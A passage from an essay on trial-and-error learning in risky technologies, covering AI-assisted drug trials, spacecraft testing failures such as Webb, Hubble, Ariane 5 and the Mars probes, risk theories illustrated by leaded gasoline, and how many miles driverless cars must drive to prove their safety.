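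Across the industry, AI seems to help most in phase 1. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules, in which 80 to 90% passed phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. The phase 2 rate was about 40%, which is typical, though it was based on only ten molecules. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a similar pattern in newer data from small companies. In phase 1, 75% of AI-assisted programs passed, well above the rate for comparable programs without AI, but they did no better in phase 2. Too few had finished phase 3 to judge, and success rates for the whole industry had not changed.

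If every drug passed phase 1 at that 75% rate and Chancellor's other rates stayed the same, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a big improvement for the companies, but about nine in ten drugs would still fail.

One explanation for the pattern is that AI has become good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps against the disease. Most of the programs Roland counted used AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports another explanation, that well-studied targets carry less risk of safety problems regardless of who designs the drug. Patients can still be harmed in phase 1. In August 2025 Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer, stopped developing a leukemia drug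 after it contributed to the deaths of two patients.

Regulators have begun to drop some animal tests. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies, and to rely more on computer models and lab-grown human cells. That December it proposed letting developers of some antibodies skip six-month toxicity tests in monkeys. A British government plan of November 2025 aims to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026. TGN1412 partly supports this approach, since human cells, tested in the right way, showed the reaction that monkeys did not. But these changes affect only what happens before a drug reaches people. If the new methods miss a danger that animal tests would have revealed, phase 1 volunteers will be the first people exposed to it.

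### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist before running Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but he still expects trials to be necessary. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that experiments on cells, animals and people take a certain amount of time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is, and that researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. So he doubts that even very powerful AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

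Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on the drugs, because it takes a huge study to show that a drug works when it barely does. The arithmetic supports him. By a common rule of thumb, the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average recovery rate across the two groups and d is the difference between their rates. If 50% of patients recover on placebo and 55% on the drug, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If 90% recover on the drug, 21 per group are enough. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months, and thinks two months would have been possible. If a very good drug takes about a year and needs only "a few tries", and AI develops many drugs in parallel, medicine could still change completely within a decade.

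The two-month figure is hard to believe. Volunteers in Moderna's trial received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers began counting infections two weeks after the second. Two months on that schedule would have left under three weeks to collect enough cases, even if the company had skipped the earlier phases. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have been faster, but it would have revealed little about rare side effects.

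The formula also covers only how well a drug works. A trial of a drug that cures nearly everyone may need just 21 patients per group to show that it works, but if none of the 21 patients who take it has a serious side effect, that shows only that the rate of such effects is below about one in seven. The number of people needed to find a rare harm doesn't shrink as the drug gets better. People may reasonably accept more uncertainty about a drug that cures a fatal disease, so regulators can approve it sooner, but rare harms will then be discovered among the patients who use it after approval.

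Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* makes a more practical objection. In a 2026 interview, Amodei guessed that better drugs would bring trials down to about a year. Teslo replies that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to run the trial. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of older women, shows the difference. Researchers have an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers must wait for enough bones to break. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

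Teslo adds that AI itself needs data from human trials. Most systems for drug design have learned from cells and animals, and data from people arrive only as fast as researchers can run studies on them. Amodei answers in the essay that AI will act as a biologist, inventing better measurements and experiments as well as analyzing existing data. This could reduce the number of failed attempts, but a trial that counts bone fractures would still have to wait for them to occur.

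But much of the delay has nothing to do with biology. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports that the median time from first human trial to approval reached 10 years in 2025, and it lists slow enrollment and gaps between trials among the causes. Moderna closed most of those gaps by overlapping its trial phases while the government paid. Teslo recommends letting early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, as Australia does, and she thinks AI can help with paperwork and with matching patients to trials. People could make these changes with or without better AI, so the current pace of trials is a poor guide to how fast they could be.

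For slow diseases, the largest time saving would come from measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get the FDA to accept bone density for this purpose, held up mainly by scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process. But the FDA had some reason to be careful. In a trial published in 1990, women with osteoporosis who took fluoride increased their spinal bone density by about a third, but had more fractures outside the spine than women on placebo.

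## Spacecraft: systems that must work the first time

Unlike a drug trial, which doctors can stop when a patient falls ill, a space telescope cannot be recalled after launch. Its builders have to find its faults on the ground, where no test fully reproduces space. For this reason, some writers compare aligning a powerful AI to launching a space probe. Nearly all of the ground testing checks the telescope's performance rather than its safety, because a telescope that fails to open wastes money and years of effort but injures nobody.

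### How the Webb telescope opened

The James Webb Space Telescope was too wide to fit in any rocket, so NASA launched it folded up in December 2021. It opened over two weeks on its way to a point about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, far beyond the reach of astronauts. Engineers counted 344 single points of failure, meaning items without a backup whose failure could end the mission. That was about three times as many as for a landing on Mars, according to NASA's science chief, Thomas Zurbuchen, in Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021).

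A simple calculation shows how reliable each item had to be. If each works with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is r^344. With r at 99.9%, this gives

0.999^344 ≈ 0.71

So if each item failed once in a thousand tries, Webb would still have had a 29% chance of failure. For a 95% chance of success, each item could fail no more than about once in 6,700 tries. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take about 20,000 trials of every item without a failure.

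Nobody ran that many trials. Engineers relied instead on calculations, tests of parts and safety margins. The solar panels, for example, can supply more than 2 kilowatts, while the observatory uses 1.5.

The sunshield was the hardest part to test. Its five thin sheets, each about the size of a tennis court, keep sunlight off a telescope that has to stay below about −230 °C. If the sheets had torn or failed to open fully, the mission would have been lost. No vacuum chamber could hold the open shield. *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025), an account by the telescope's designers, describes how they tested engineering models at room temperature and a one-third-scale model in a vacuum chamber. They used computer models of the shield's structure and temperature to connect the two kinds of test. In space, the shield's 8 motors, 90 cables and 400 pulleys all worked.

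The telescope itself did fit in a chamber, so in 2017 engineers cooled the mirrors and instruments together for about three months to check how they focused light. They had already rehearsed the handling and testing on a partial copy called Pathfinder. *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (2023) describes a separate team that checked the most important optical results with its own software and often with different methods. The main mirror had 18 movable segments, which controllers aligned after launch, so it did not have to be perfect when it arrived.

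Testing revealed some faults and caused others. Webb's sunshield tore in several places during a practice unfolding in 2017, and in 2018 screws and washers came loose when engineers blasted the spacecraft with noise to imitate a launch. A review board led by Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, estimated that avoidable mistakes by workers had added about $600 million and 18 months to the project. In the late 1990s NASA hoped to launch Webb around 2007 for roughly $1 billion. The final cost was nearly $10 billion, and some 20,000 people had worked on the telescope, as Shapiro reported in *The James Webb telescope had 344 ‘single point failures’ before launch* (2022).

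By late 2020 the managers had to decide when to stop testing. Two NASA engineers, Leitner and Hyde (2022), assessed whether more testing would remove more risks than it created, and NASA decided against more testing. This limit on trial and error is unusual because each trial slightly wears the only copy of the spacecraft.

Controllers opened Webb one step at a time and could pause between steps, as they did when some motors ran warmer than expected. Once everything was open, only 49 of the 344 single points of failure remained, according to *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (2022). During the first six months, Webb also entered a protective "safe mode" seven times when its software detected a problem. Engineers could then find the cause and continue, so Webb had some room for trial and error even on its only flight.

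The *Origins Space Telescope Mission Concept Study Report* (2019) describes a proposed successor to Webb that was designed to avoid Webb's problem. The observatory would have very few moving parts and no credible single point of failure, and it would be small enough for engineers to test whole in an existing vacuum chamber, including the opening of its sunshield.

### Hubble's mirror

NASA learned from the Hubble Space Telescope to use independent optical checks. Two months after Hubble's launch in April 1990, the agency announced that the telescope could not focus properly. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the main mirror very smoothly but to the wrong shape, leaving its edge too flat by about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair.

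The company had guided the polishing with an optical instrument called a null corrector. United Press International (1990) reported that investigators found the instrument still at the factory, with a spacing inside it off by about a millimeter. The measurements made with it agreed with each other because they all contained the same error.

Two other instruments had shown that something was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), senior staff at the company dismissed those readings as the product of faulty equipment because they trusted the more precise instrument. Even a fairly crude test of the assembled telescope would have exposed the error, but NASA had skipped such a test to save money.

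Astronauts repaired Hubble in December 1993. NASA had designed it for visits by the space shuttle, and engineers worked out the mirror's actual shape from the faulty null corrector. They could therefore build small mirrors with the opposite error and a new camera with the correction built in.

### Ariane 5's first flight

On June 4, 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket swerved and broke up about half a minute after liftoff. The cause was software that had worked on every flight of the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

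The rocket tracked its position and direction with two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve. Part of their software lined up the sensors before launch. It had no use after liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds because this had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. It calculated a number that grew with the rocket's sideways speed, then stored it in a space that could only hold values up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large to store.

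The reserve unit shut down, and the active one did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a turn that had never happened. Having a second unit protected the rocket against a broken part, but not against a mistake in the program, because both units ran the same program.

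The programmers had looked for this kind of error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that they found seven numbers that might grow too large and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those numbers would stay within safe limits, which was true of Ariane 4 but not of Ariane 5.

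Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding a guidance unit the signals it would receive on Ariane 5's planned path. But the project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit with it. The partners had planned to include real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they substituted a computer model because they considered the real units already proven and doubted that the simulated signals would be precise enough. After the crash, investigators reproduced the failure by running the actual software with the actual flight path.

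The software's clean record on Ariane 4 was good evidence that it worked on that rocket's trajectory, but almost no evidence that it would work on a faster one. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

### Two losses at Mars

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on December 3, 1999. Each of its three legs had a sensor that would detect the ground and trigger engine shutdown. The engineers knew that the legs could jolt these sensors when they unfolded, about 1,500 meters up, and the software was supposed to ignore the resulting signals. But the software stored any false signal that lasted for two readings, a hundredth of a second apart. When the lander began to use the sensors at 40 meters, the stored signal would have shut off the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per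 second instead of 2.4.

*Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, traces the error to one missing line of code. The rule against using the sensors too early had been left out of the software requirements, so nobody tested for it. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, ran a full-scale test of the legs. But Young, who also led an outside review of these losses, told reporters that the sensors gave no signal because someone had wired them wrongly, and that the company did not repeat the test after fixing the wiring (Spaceflight Now). In every later test on a similar lander at Martian temperatures, at least one leg gave a long enough false signal.

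Experts had come close to finding this fault by calculation as well. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 listed what could go wrong, including an early touchdown signal, but they accepted Lockheed Martin's description of how the software would handle it.

These gaps were partly due to money. According to JPL, the project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and used analysis in place of tests where it could. To save more, it had the lander send back no data during the descent. Without that data, nobody can confirm that the sensor fault caused the loss, though it very probably did. Two small probes that traveled with the lander also disappeared. Managers had cancelled the full impact test of their design. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, lists four plausible causes but could not determine which was responsible,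 so the loss taught the probes' designers very little.

Ten weeks earlier, NASA had lost Mars Climate Orbiter because of a mix-up in units. Software on the ground reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigators expected newton-seconds, so they underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter passed about 57 kilometers above Mars instead of 226, too low to survive. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. The navigators had noticed odd figures in April, five months before arrival, but tried to resolve them by email and never did.

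### Starship and the Space Launch System

Rocket builders can run more trials if they can build many copies of a rocket. SpaceX has launched its Starship rocket on fifteen test flights since April 2023, expecting to lose many of the vehicles. It wants to catch both the booster and the upper stage with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again.

| Flights | Dates | Outcome | What SpaceX learned |
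|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | April 2023 to March 2024 | All ships and boosters lost, though the third ship reached space | The first launch tore up its concrete pad, so later ones used a water-cooled steel plate |
| 4–6 | June to November 2024 | All three ships survived reentry, and the tower caught one booster | Heat damaged the steering flaps, so the next version had smaller ones in a more sheltered position |
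| 7–9 | January to May 2025 | All three ships lost, but the tower caught two boosters | Vibration, engine and fuel-system faults appeared in the redesigned ship |
| 10–11 | August to October 2025 | Both ships completed their flights | Removing some heat-shield tiles on purpose showed how much damage the ship could take |
| 12–13 | May to July 2026 | Ships of a third version reached the Indian Ocean | The new boosters failed to restart all the engines needed for their return |
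| 14–15 | September to November 2026 | Both ships reached a stable orbit, and the tower caught the second | A ship could return from orbit to its launch site |

The fifteenth flight lasted 22.5 hours, and the ship circled Earth 14 times, according to The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026). Its booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel signal stopped the engines too early. SpaceX had still not reused a ship. It had reused two boosters, though one first needed 9 of its 33 engines replaced, according to Folhapress' *Segundo voo perfeito do Starship abre nova fase no programa* (2025). A sixteenth flight could come as early as December 16, 2026, according to TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026).

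Some of these failures would have been hard to find any other way. On the seventh flight, the ship vibrated several times more strongly than in ground tests, which caused a fuel leak and a fire. Other failures were more avoidable. SpaceX had expected the first launch pad to survive because concrete had withstood an engine test at about half power.

The method is expensive and exposes people outside the program to some of the risk. SpaceX has spent at least $15 billion of its own money on Starship, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico*. That is more than Webb cost, although that sum also covers factories and launch sites. Two ships that exploded during tests in early 2025 scattered wreckage over the Atlantic and the Caribbean, and air traffic controllers had to divert airliners.

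NASA developed its own Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, in the opposite way. It relied on years of analysis and ground tests, and on engines that had already flown on the space shuttle. The rocket worked on both of its first two launches. The first, in November 2022, was about six years late and sent an empty Orion capsule around the Moon. The second carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

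Even so, the first flight revealed a problem that NASA's analysis had missed. Gas built up inside Orion's heat shield and caused it to lose chunks of charred material in more than 100 places. Engineers reproduced the effect on the ground and changed the capsule's return path for the second flight. If NASA had skipped the uncrewed flight, astronauts would have been aboard when the problem first appeared.

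Neither rocket has flown enough to prove that it is safe. The Space Launch System had flown only once, successfully, when NASA put people on it, which is as weak statistically as the single Trinity test. The last six Starship ships all reached their planned landing areas. Under the exact form of the rule of three, six successes exclude failure rates above 39%. Only four of those ships were the current version, and four successes exclude only rates above 53%. NASA's confidence in its rocket came mainly from what engineers knew about the parts.

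NASA's Moon program now combines the two approaches. NASA is paying SpaceX to land astronauts on the Moon, and plans to practice docking Orion with Starship, a rival lander or both in Earth orbit in 2027, before a landing as early as 2028 (KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026)). SpaceX must first show that Starship can refuel in orbit, which it has never done.

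### What first-time success rested on

Webb was a first try that drew heavily on earlier experience. It launched on an Ariane 5, a rocket that had flown more than 100 times since its failure in 1996, and the launch was so accurate that Webb saved enough fuel to roughly double its planned ten-year life. Engineers had already learned from Hubble and other telescopes how to test large mirrors and how instruments behave in space. The unfolding was new, but it depended on motors, cables and latches that engineers could test separately and on well-understood physics.

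Known physics explains the flaw in Hubble's mirror and the losses of Ariane 5 and the Mars orbiter, and probably the loss of the lander. In each case a feasible ground test would have exposed the mistake, but the engineers skipped it or ignored its result because they trusted an instrument, an earlier success or another team's work. These failures therefore do not show that calculation and ground testing are useless for such machines. Starship's vibration is better evidence for flight testing, because it came from fuel, engines and structure interacting in conditions that the ground tests had not matched.

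The cold and vacuum of space also do not change in response to what designers do, so a measurement from one mission remains useful for the next. Engineers can still be surprised, as in May 2022, when a speck of dust did more damage to one of Webb's mirror segments than they had expected from a single impact. The telescope still performed better than required. Dust strikes at random, whereas an intelligent opponent would have looked for one of the 49 parts that still had no backup.

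## Theories of when society can learn by trial and error

A fuel, a pesticide or a power plant can harm people who had no part in the decision to use it, unlike a space telescope. Since the 1970s, political scientists, sociologists and philosophers have argued about when a society can start using such a technology and correct its mistakes afterward. Leaded gasoline is a hard case for all their theories because it harmed nearly everyone, slowly and in small doses.

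### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites unevenly. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, began selling the mixture in February 1923.

The concentrated additive soon proved dangerous. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to study the diluted fuel. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, including 134 who drove or serviced vehicles that ran on leaded gasoline, and found no clear case of poisoning from it. By the rule of three, the absence of clear cases among those 134 men suggests that the rate of obvious poisoning was below about 2% after at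 most two or three years of exposure.

In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban on leaded gasoline. But it warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause harm it could not yet detect, and it asked for further publicly funded studies. The government did not fund them, and for the next four decades most of the research came from industry-funded scientists. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

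By the early 1970s, Americans were burning more than 200,000 tons of lead a year in gasoline. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson had argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Doctors had assumed the usual level was healthy because they had almost no unexposed people to compare with. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in children's baby teeth. The children with the most lead scored about 4.5 points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, although none had shown symptoms of poisoning.

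No parent or doctor could notice such a small loss in one child. IQ scores typically vary by about 15 points around the average. The rule of thumb for the size of drug trials, adapted to test scores, gives the number of children a study needs in each group:

n ≈ 16 × 15² ÷ 4.5² ≈ 178

The best evidence that gasoline was a major source of lead exposure came when the United States began removing lead from it. From 1975, most new American cars needed unleaded fuel because they had catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also limiting lead in gasoline for health reasons. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline of lead in gasoline. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after it was first sold, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling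 it for cars. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from gasoline had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of nearly three points.

### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that modern societies usually allow too few trials. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may introduce a technology until its problems have been solved.

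He argues that nobody can prove in advance that something new is safe, because nobody can list all its dangers. In his view, small trials reveal some of the unknown dangers while the damage is still limited. A society that forbids trials until it has proof of safety therefore never gets the information it needs for that proof.

Wildavsky adds that benefit and danger often come from the same activity. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run, but regular running lowers the risk for the rest of the day. Forbidding running would remove the smaller danger and increase the larger one. A society that rejects every risky technology also gives up wealth, which buys food, housing, sanitation and medical care. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favors less regulation, concludes from this argument that a safety rule should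 save more people than it kills by making society poorer.

Earthquakes illustrate how wealth helps a society survive disasters. The 1971 San Fernando earthquake killed about 65 people in California, while a slightly weaker one killed thousands in Managua, Nicaragua, in 1972. Wealth explains only part of the difference, because the Managua earthquake struck directly beneath the city. California also had strict building codes, which are a form of prevention, although engineers had written them in response to earlier earthquakes.

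Wildavsky therefore concludes that societies should put more effort into "resilience", the ability to cope with surprises and recover, and less into "anticipation", the attempt to predict and prevent particular dangers. Money spent guarding against a danger that never arrives is no longer available for one that does. Four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist.

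In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm instead of relying on trial and error. A decade earlier, he and Weiner had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". But Wildavsky also objected to letting the smallest chance of irreversible disaster outweigh every other consideration, because someone can imagine such a disaster for almost any technology. His opponents can accept nearly all of this argument and still disagree with him about which imagined disasters are likely enough to try to prevent.

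The economic part of the argument also has weaknesses. Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in a mostly favorable review of *Searching for Safety* (1988), agreed that rich societies are healthier on average but pointed out that more wealth does not always bring better health. For example, people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada.

Leaded gasoline shows a different weakness in relying on resilience, which works only if people notice the damage and can recover from it. For decades hardly anyone noticed the damage from lead, and children do not fully recover from its effects on the brain. Leaded fuel allowed more powerful and efficient engines, so it had some of the benefits Wildavsky emphasized, but being wealthier did not protect Americans from the lead.

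### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that those effects become clear only as people deploy the technology and build it into their economic and social life. By then, changing it is slow and expensive.

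Lead in gasoline was one of Collingridge's examples. In 1925 sellers could withdraw the additive within weeks, and they did stop selling it for about a year. By 1970 carmakers had designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and refiners had built plants that relied on lead to provide it.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct, meaning that mistakes are quick and cheap to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. Suppose an electric utility can order one large plant that takes ten years to build, or ten small ones that take two years each. If it builds the small plants one or two at a time, it can change the design after the first, or stop if demand falls. With the large plant, it learns about a mistake only after spending all the money.

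This flexibility can make power more expensive, because large plants often produce it more cheaply. The advice also does more to make a technology easier to change than to reveal its harms early. If refiners had kept alternatives to lead in use, such as alcohol blends, the country could have switched sooner after 1965. But that would not have revealed the harm any earlier, and a mistake that takes forty years to discover is not easy to correct by Collingridge's own definition.

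### Making errors survivable

Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked in *Averting Catastrophe* why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and gene splicing had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They found American regulators' methods more sensible than they had expected, having assumed that the regulators had done a poor job.

Trial and error works well, they argue, if the effects of errors are bearable and people get clear information about those errors fairly soon. Early pesticides sometimes met both conditions. In the 1870s American beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying after farmers sprayed orchards. Entomologists enclosed a tree and some bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s government advisers were telling farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming. The effects of other pesticide errors took much longer to appear.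 By the 1920s some orchard soils contained more than forty times the natural amount of arsenic, and young trees struggled to grow in them.

When one of the conditions is missing, Morone and Woodhouse advise regulators to create it. If an error could be disastrous, regulators should first limit the damage it can do, then learn by trial and error. If results arrive too slowly, they can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium enrichment. They should also test for the worst dangers in advance, starting with the most important, and loosen or tighten the rules as evidence comes in.

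Gene splicing came closest to this ideal. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg proposed putting DNA from a virus that causes tumors in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and cause an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment. Scientists suspended the riskiest work in 1974. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned six kinds of experiment and required precautions for the rest. These included physical barriers in laboratories and, for the more dangerous work, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

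Researchers then tested whether these protections worked. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the most common laboratory bacteria, and all of the bacteria died within days. In another experiment, scientists tried to create a hazard by inserting a virus's DNA into bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and by spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment. A few scientists objected that the illness in mice showed a new route of infection, but decades of further work have not produced the feared epidemic.

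Engineers could not test the worst case for a large nuclear reactor or guarantee containment, and Morone and Woodhouse think this is why the argument over nuclear safety never ended. After each added precaution, people could still ask whether engineers had overlooked some other sequence of failures.

Theory can help when harm is slow and widespread, as it did with damage to the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. Within about a year, balloon samples and laboratory tests confirmed the first steps of the process. The United States banned most uses in spray cans before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. Morone and Woodhouse thought the eventual damage might be somewhat less than scientists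 had first expected, but in 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies tend to manage risks better where they understand how the harm happens. Ozone depletion fits that pattern. Lead fits it less well, because doctors knew it was a poison but not how small a dose could do damage.

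### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that people could learn to make every kind of system safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems have serious accidents because of how their parts fit together. In a system with "interactive complexity", small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot immediately understand. A "tightly coupled" system has little slack, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. If a system has both properties, operators may have to act before they know what is wrong, and may make it worse.

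Learning from the last accident then helps less, because the next one may involve a different combination of failures. Extra alarms and backups can create new ways for parts to interact. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting gene splicing, and keeping airliners and chemical plants while making them safer.

Perrow saw Three Mile Island as several minor failures combining into an accident that the operators could not understand in time. Morone and Woodhouse agreed that nobody had foreseen the sequence, but emphasized that the reactor had withstood half a dozen errors. The average radiation dose from the accident to people living within fifty miles was less than 1% of what they receive each year from natural sources.

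Both readings are reasonable, because preventing accidents is different from surviving them. Perrow's argument is strongest where the last barrier might fail too. But he does not say how often to expect accidents, which makes his argument hard to test. He also accepted that experience had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, so these properties can change. Commercial flying has become far safer since 1984, largely because investigators study each crash and even near misses.

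His theory has little to say about leaded gasoline, which did its damage while the engines and refineries were working exactly as intended.

### Putting a technology into use as an experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, treats putting a new technology into use as an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) derives sixteen conditions for such experiments from the rules that protect patients in medical trials.

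Seven of the conditions are meant to limit harm. People should first learn what they reasonably can by other means, such as laboratory and field tests. They should then monitor the results, be able and willing to stop, contain the damage, expand use deliberately, avoid becoming locked in to the technology, and preserve society's ability to recover from surprises. Two more conditions require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility. The other seven concern the people affected, who should be informed, have some influence over the experiment, and be able to withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, vulnerable people should get extra protection, and the risks and benefits should be shared fairly. Those responsible should reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it.

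Van de Poel does not require every person's consent, as a medical trial would, because one objector could then block a technology that benefits millions. Leaded gasoline shows why the other protections matter, since a child could not opt out of breathing city air. But van de Poel offers the conditions as a framework for argument, and stronger moral reasons can override any of them. The conditions also do not specify how much monitoring is enough. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Chapter Summary*, written for an ethics textbook, notes that no institution has formally tested the idea of treating technologies as experiments.

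Morone and Woodhouse's approach applies best to leaded gasoline. Collingridge better explains why the country took so long to give it up, but Morone and Woodhouse identify the missing condition, early information about errors, and suggest how to supply it. Their rules call for first testing chemicals that are probably toxic and reach many people, and lead was an obvious candidate on both counts.

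In 1926 regulators could have allowed leaded gasoline in a few whole cities and compared residents with people elsewhere. Selling it to a few drivers in every city would have taught them much less, because the danger to each person came mainly from everyone's exhaust. Even the citywide trial might have shown only a small rise in lead levels, since there was far less traffic than in 1970 and chemists could not yet measure traces of lead reliably. Monitoring would have had to continue as use grew, with funding independent of the companies selling the additive.

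## Driverless cars and the skeptics' case that the real world slows AI

Regulators have watched driverless cars much more closely than anyone watched leaded gasoline. Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report even minor crashes to the federal government, and they have mostly opened their services one city at a time. Driverless cars are therefore probably the best-measured case of AI taking over a dangerous job in public. Google began its project in 2009, and skeptics see the long wait since then as a sign that AI will change other kinds of work slowly.

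### The miles needed to prove a car safe

In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

They treated each mile as an independent trial, so the rule of three gives

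3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven itself only about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

Also, 275 million miles would be enough only if the cars killed no one. If they killed people about as often as human drivers do, measuring their death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. That would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer because they would kill people less often. Injury rates are much easier to study because human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death. Driving 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers do.

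Kalra and Paddock's RAND study concluded that test driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before their release, so developers would need other kinds of evidence as well. Airliner certification depends on calculation for the same reason. Engineers had met this problem before. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that the RAND study ignored two aerospace papers published almost a quarter of a century earlier.

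### Simulation, safety drivers and one city at a time

Companies first tested their cars on public roads with a trained safety driver, who could take over if the software made a mistake. Engineers could then work out what the car would have done without the intervention, and so learn from crashes the driver had prevented. Companies still use this method heavily. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports that test vehicles in the state drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

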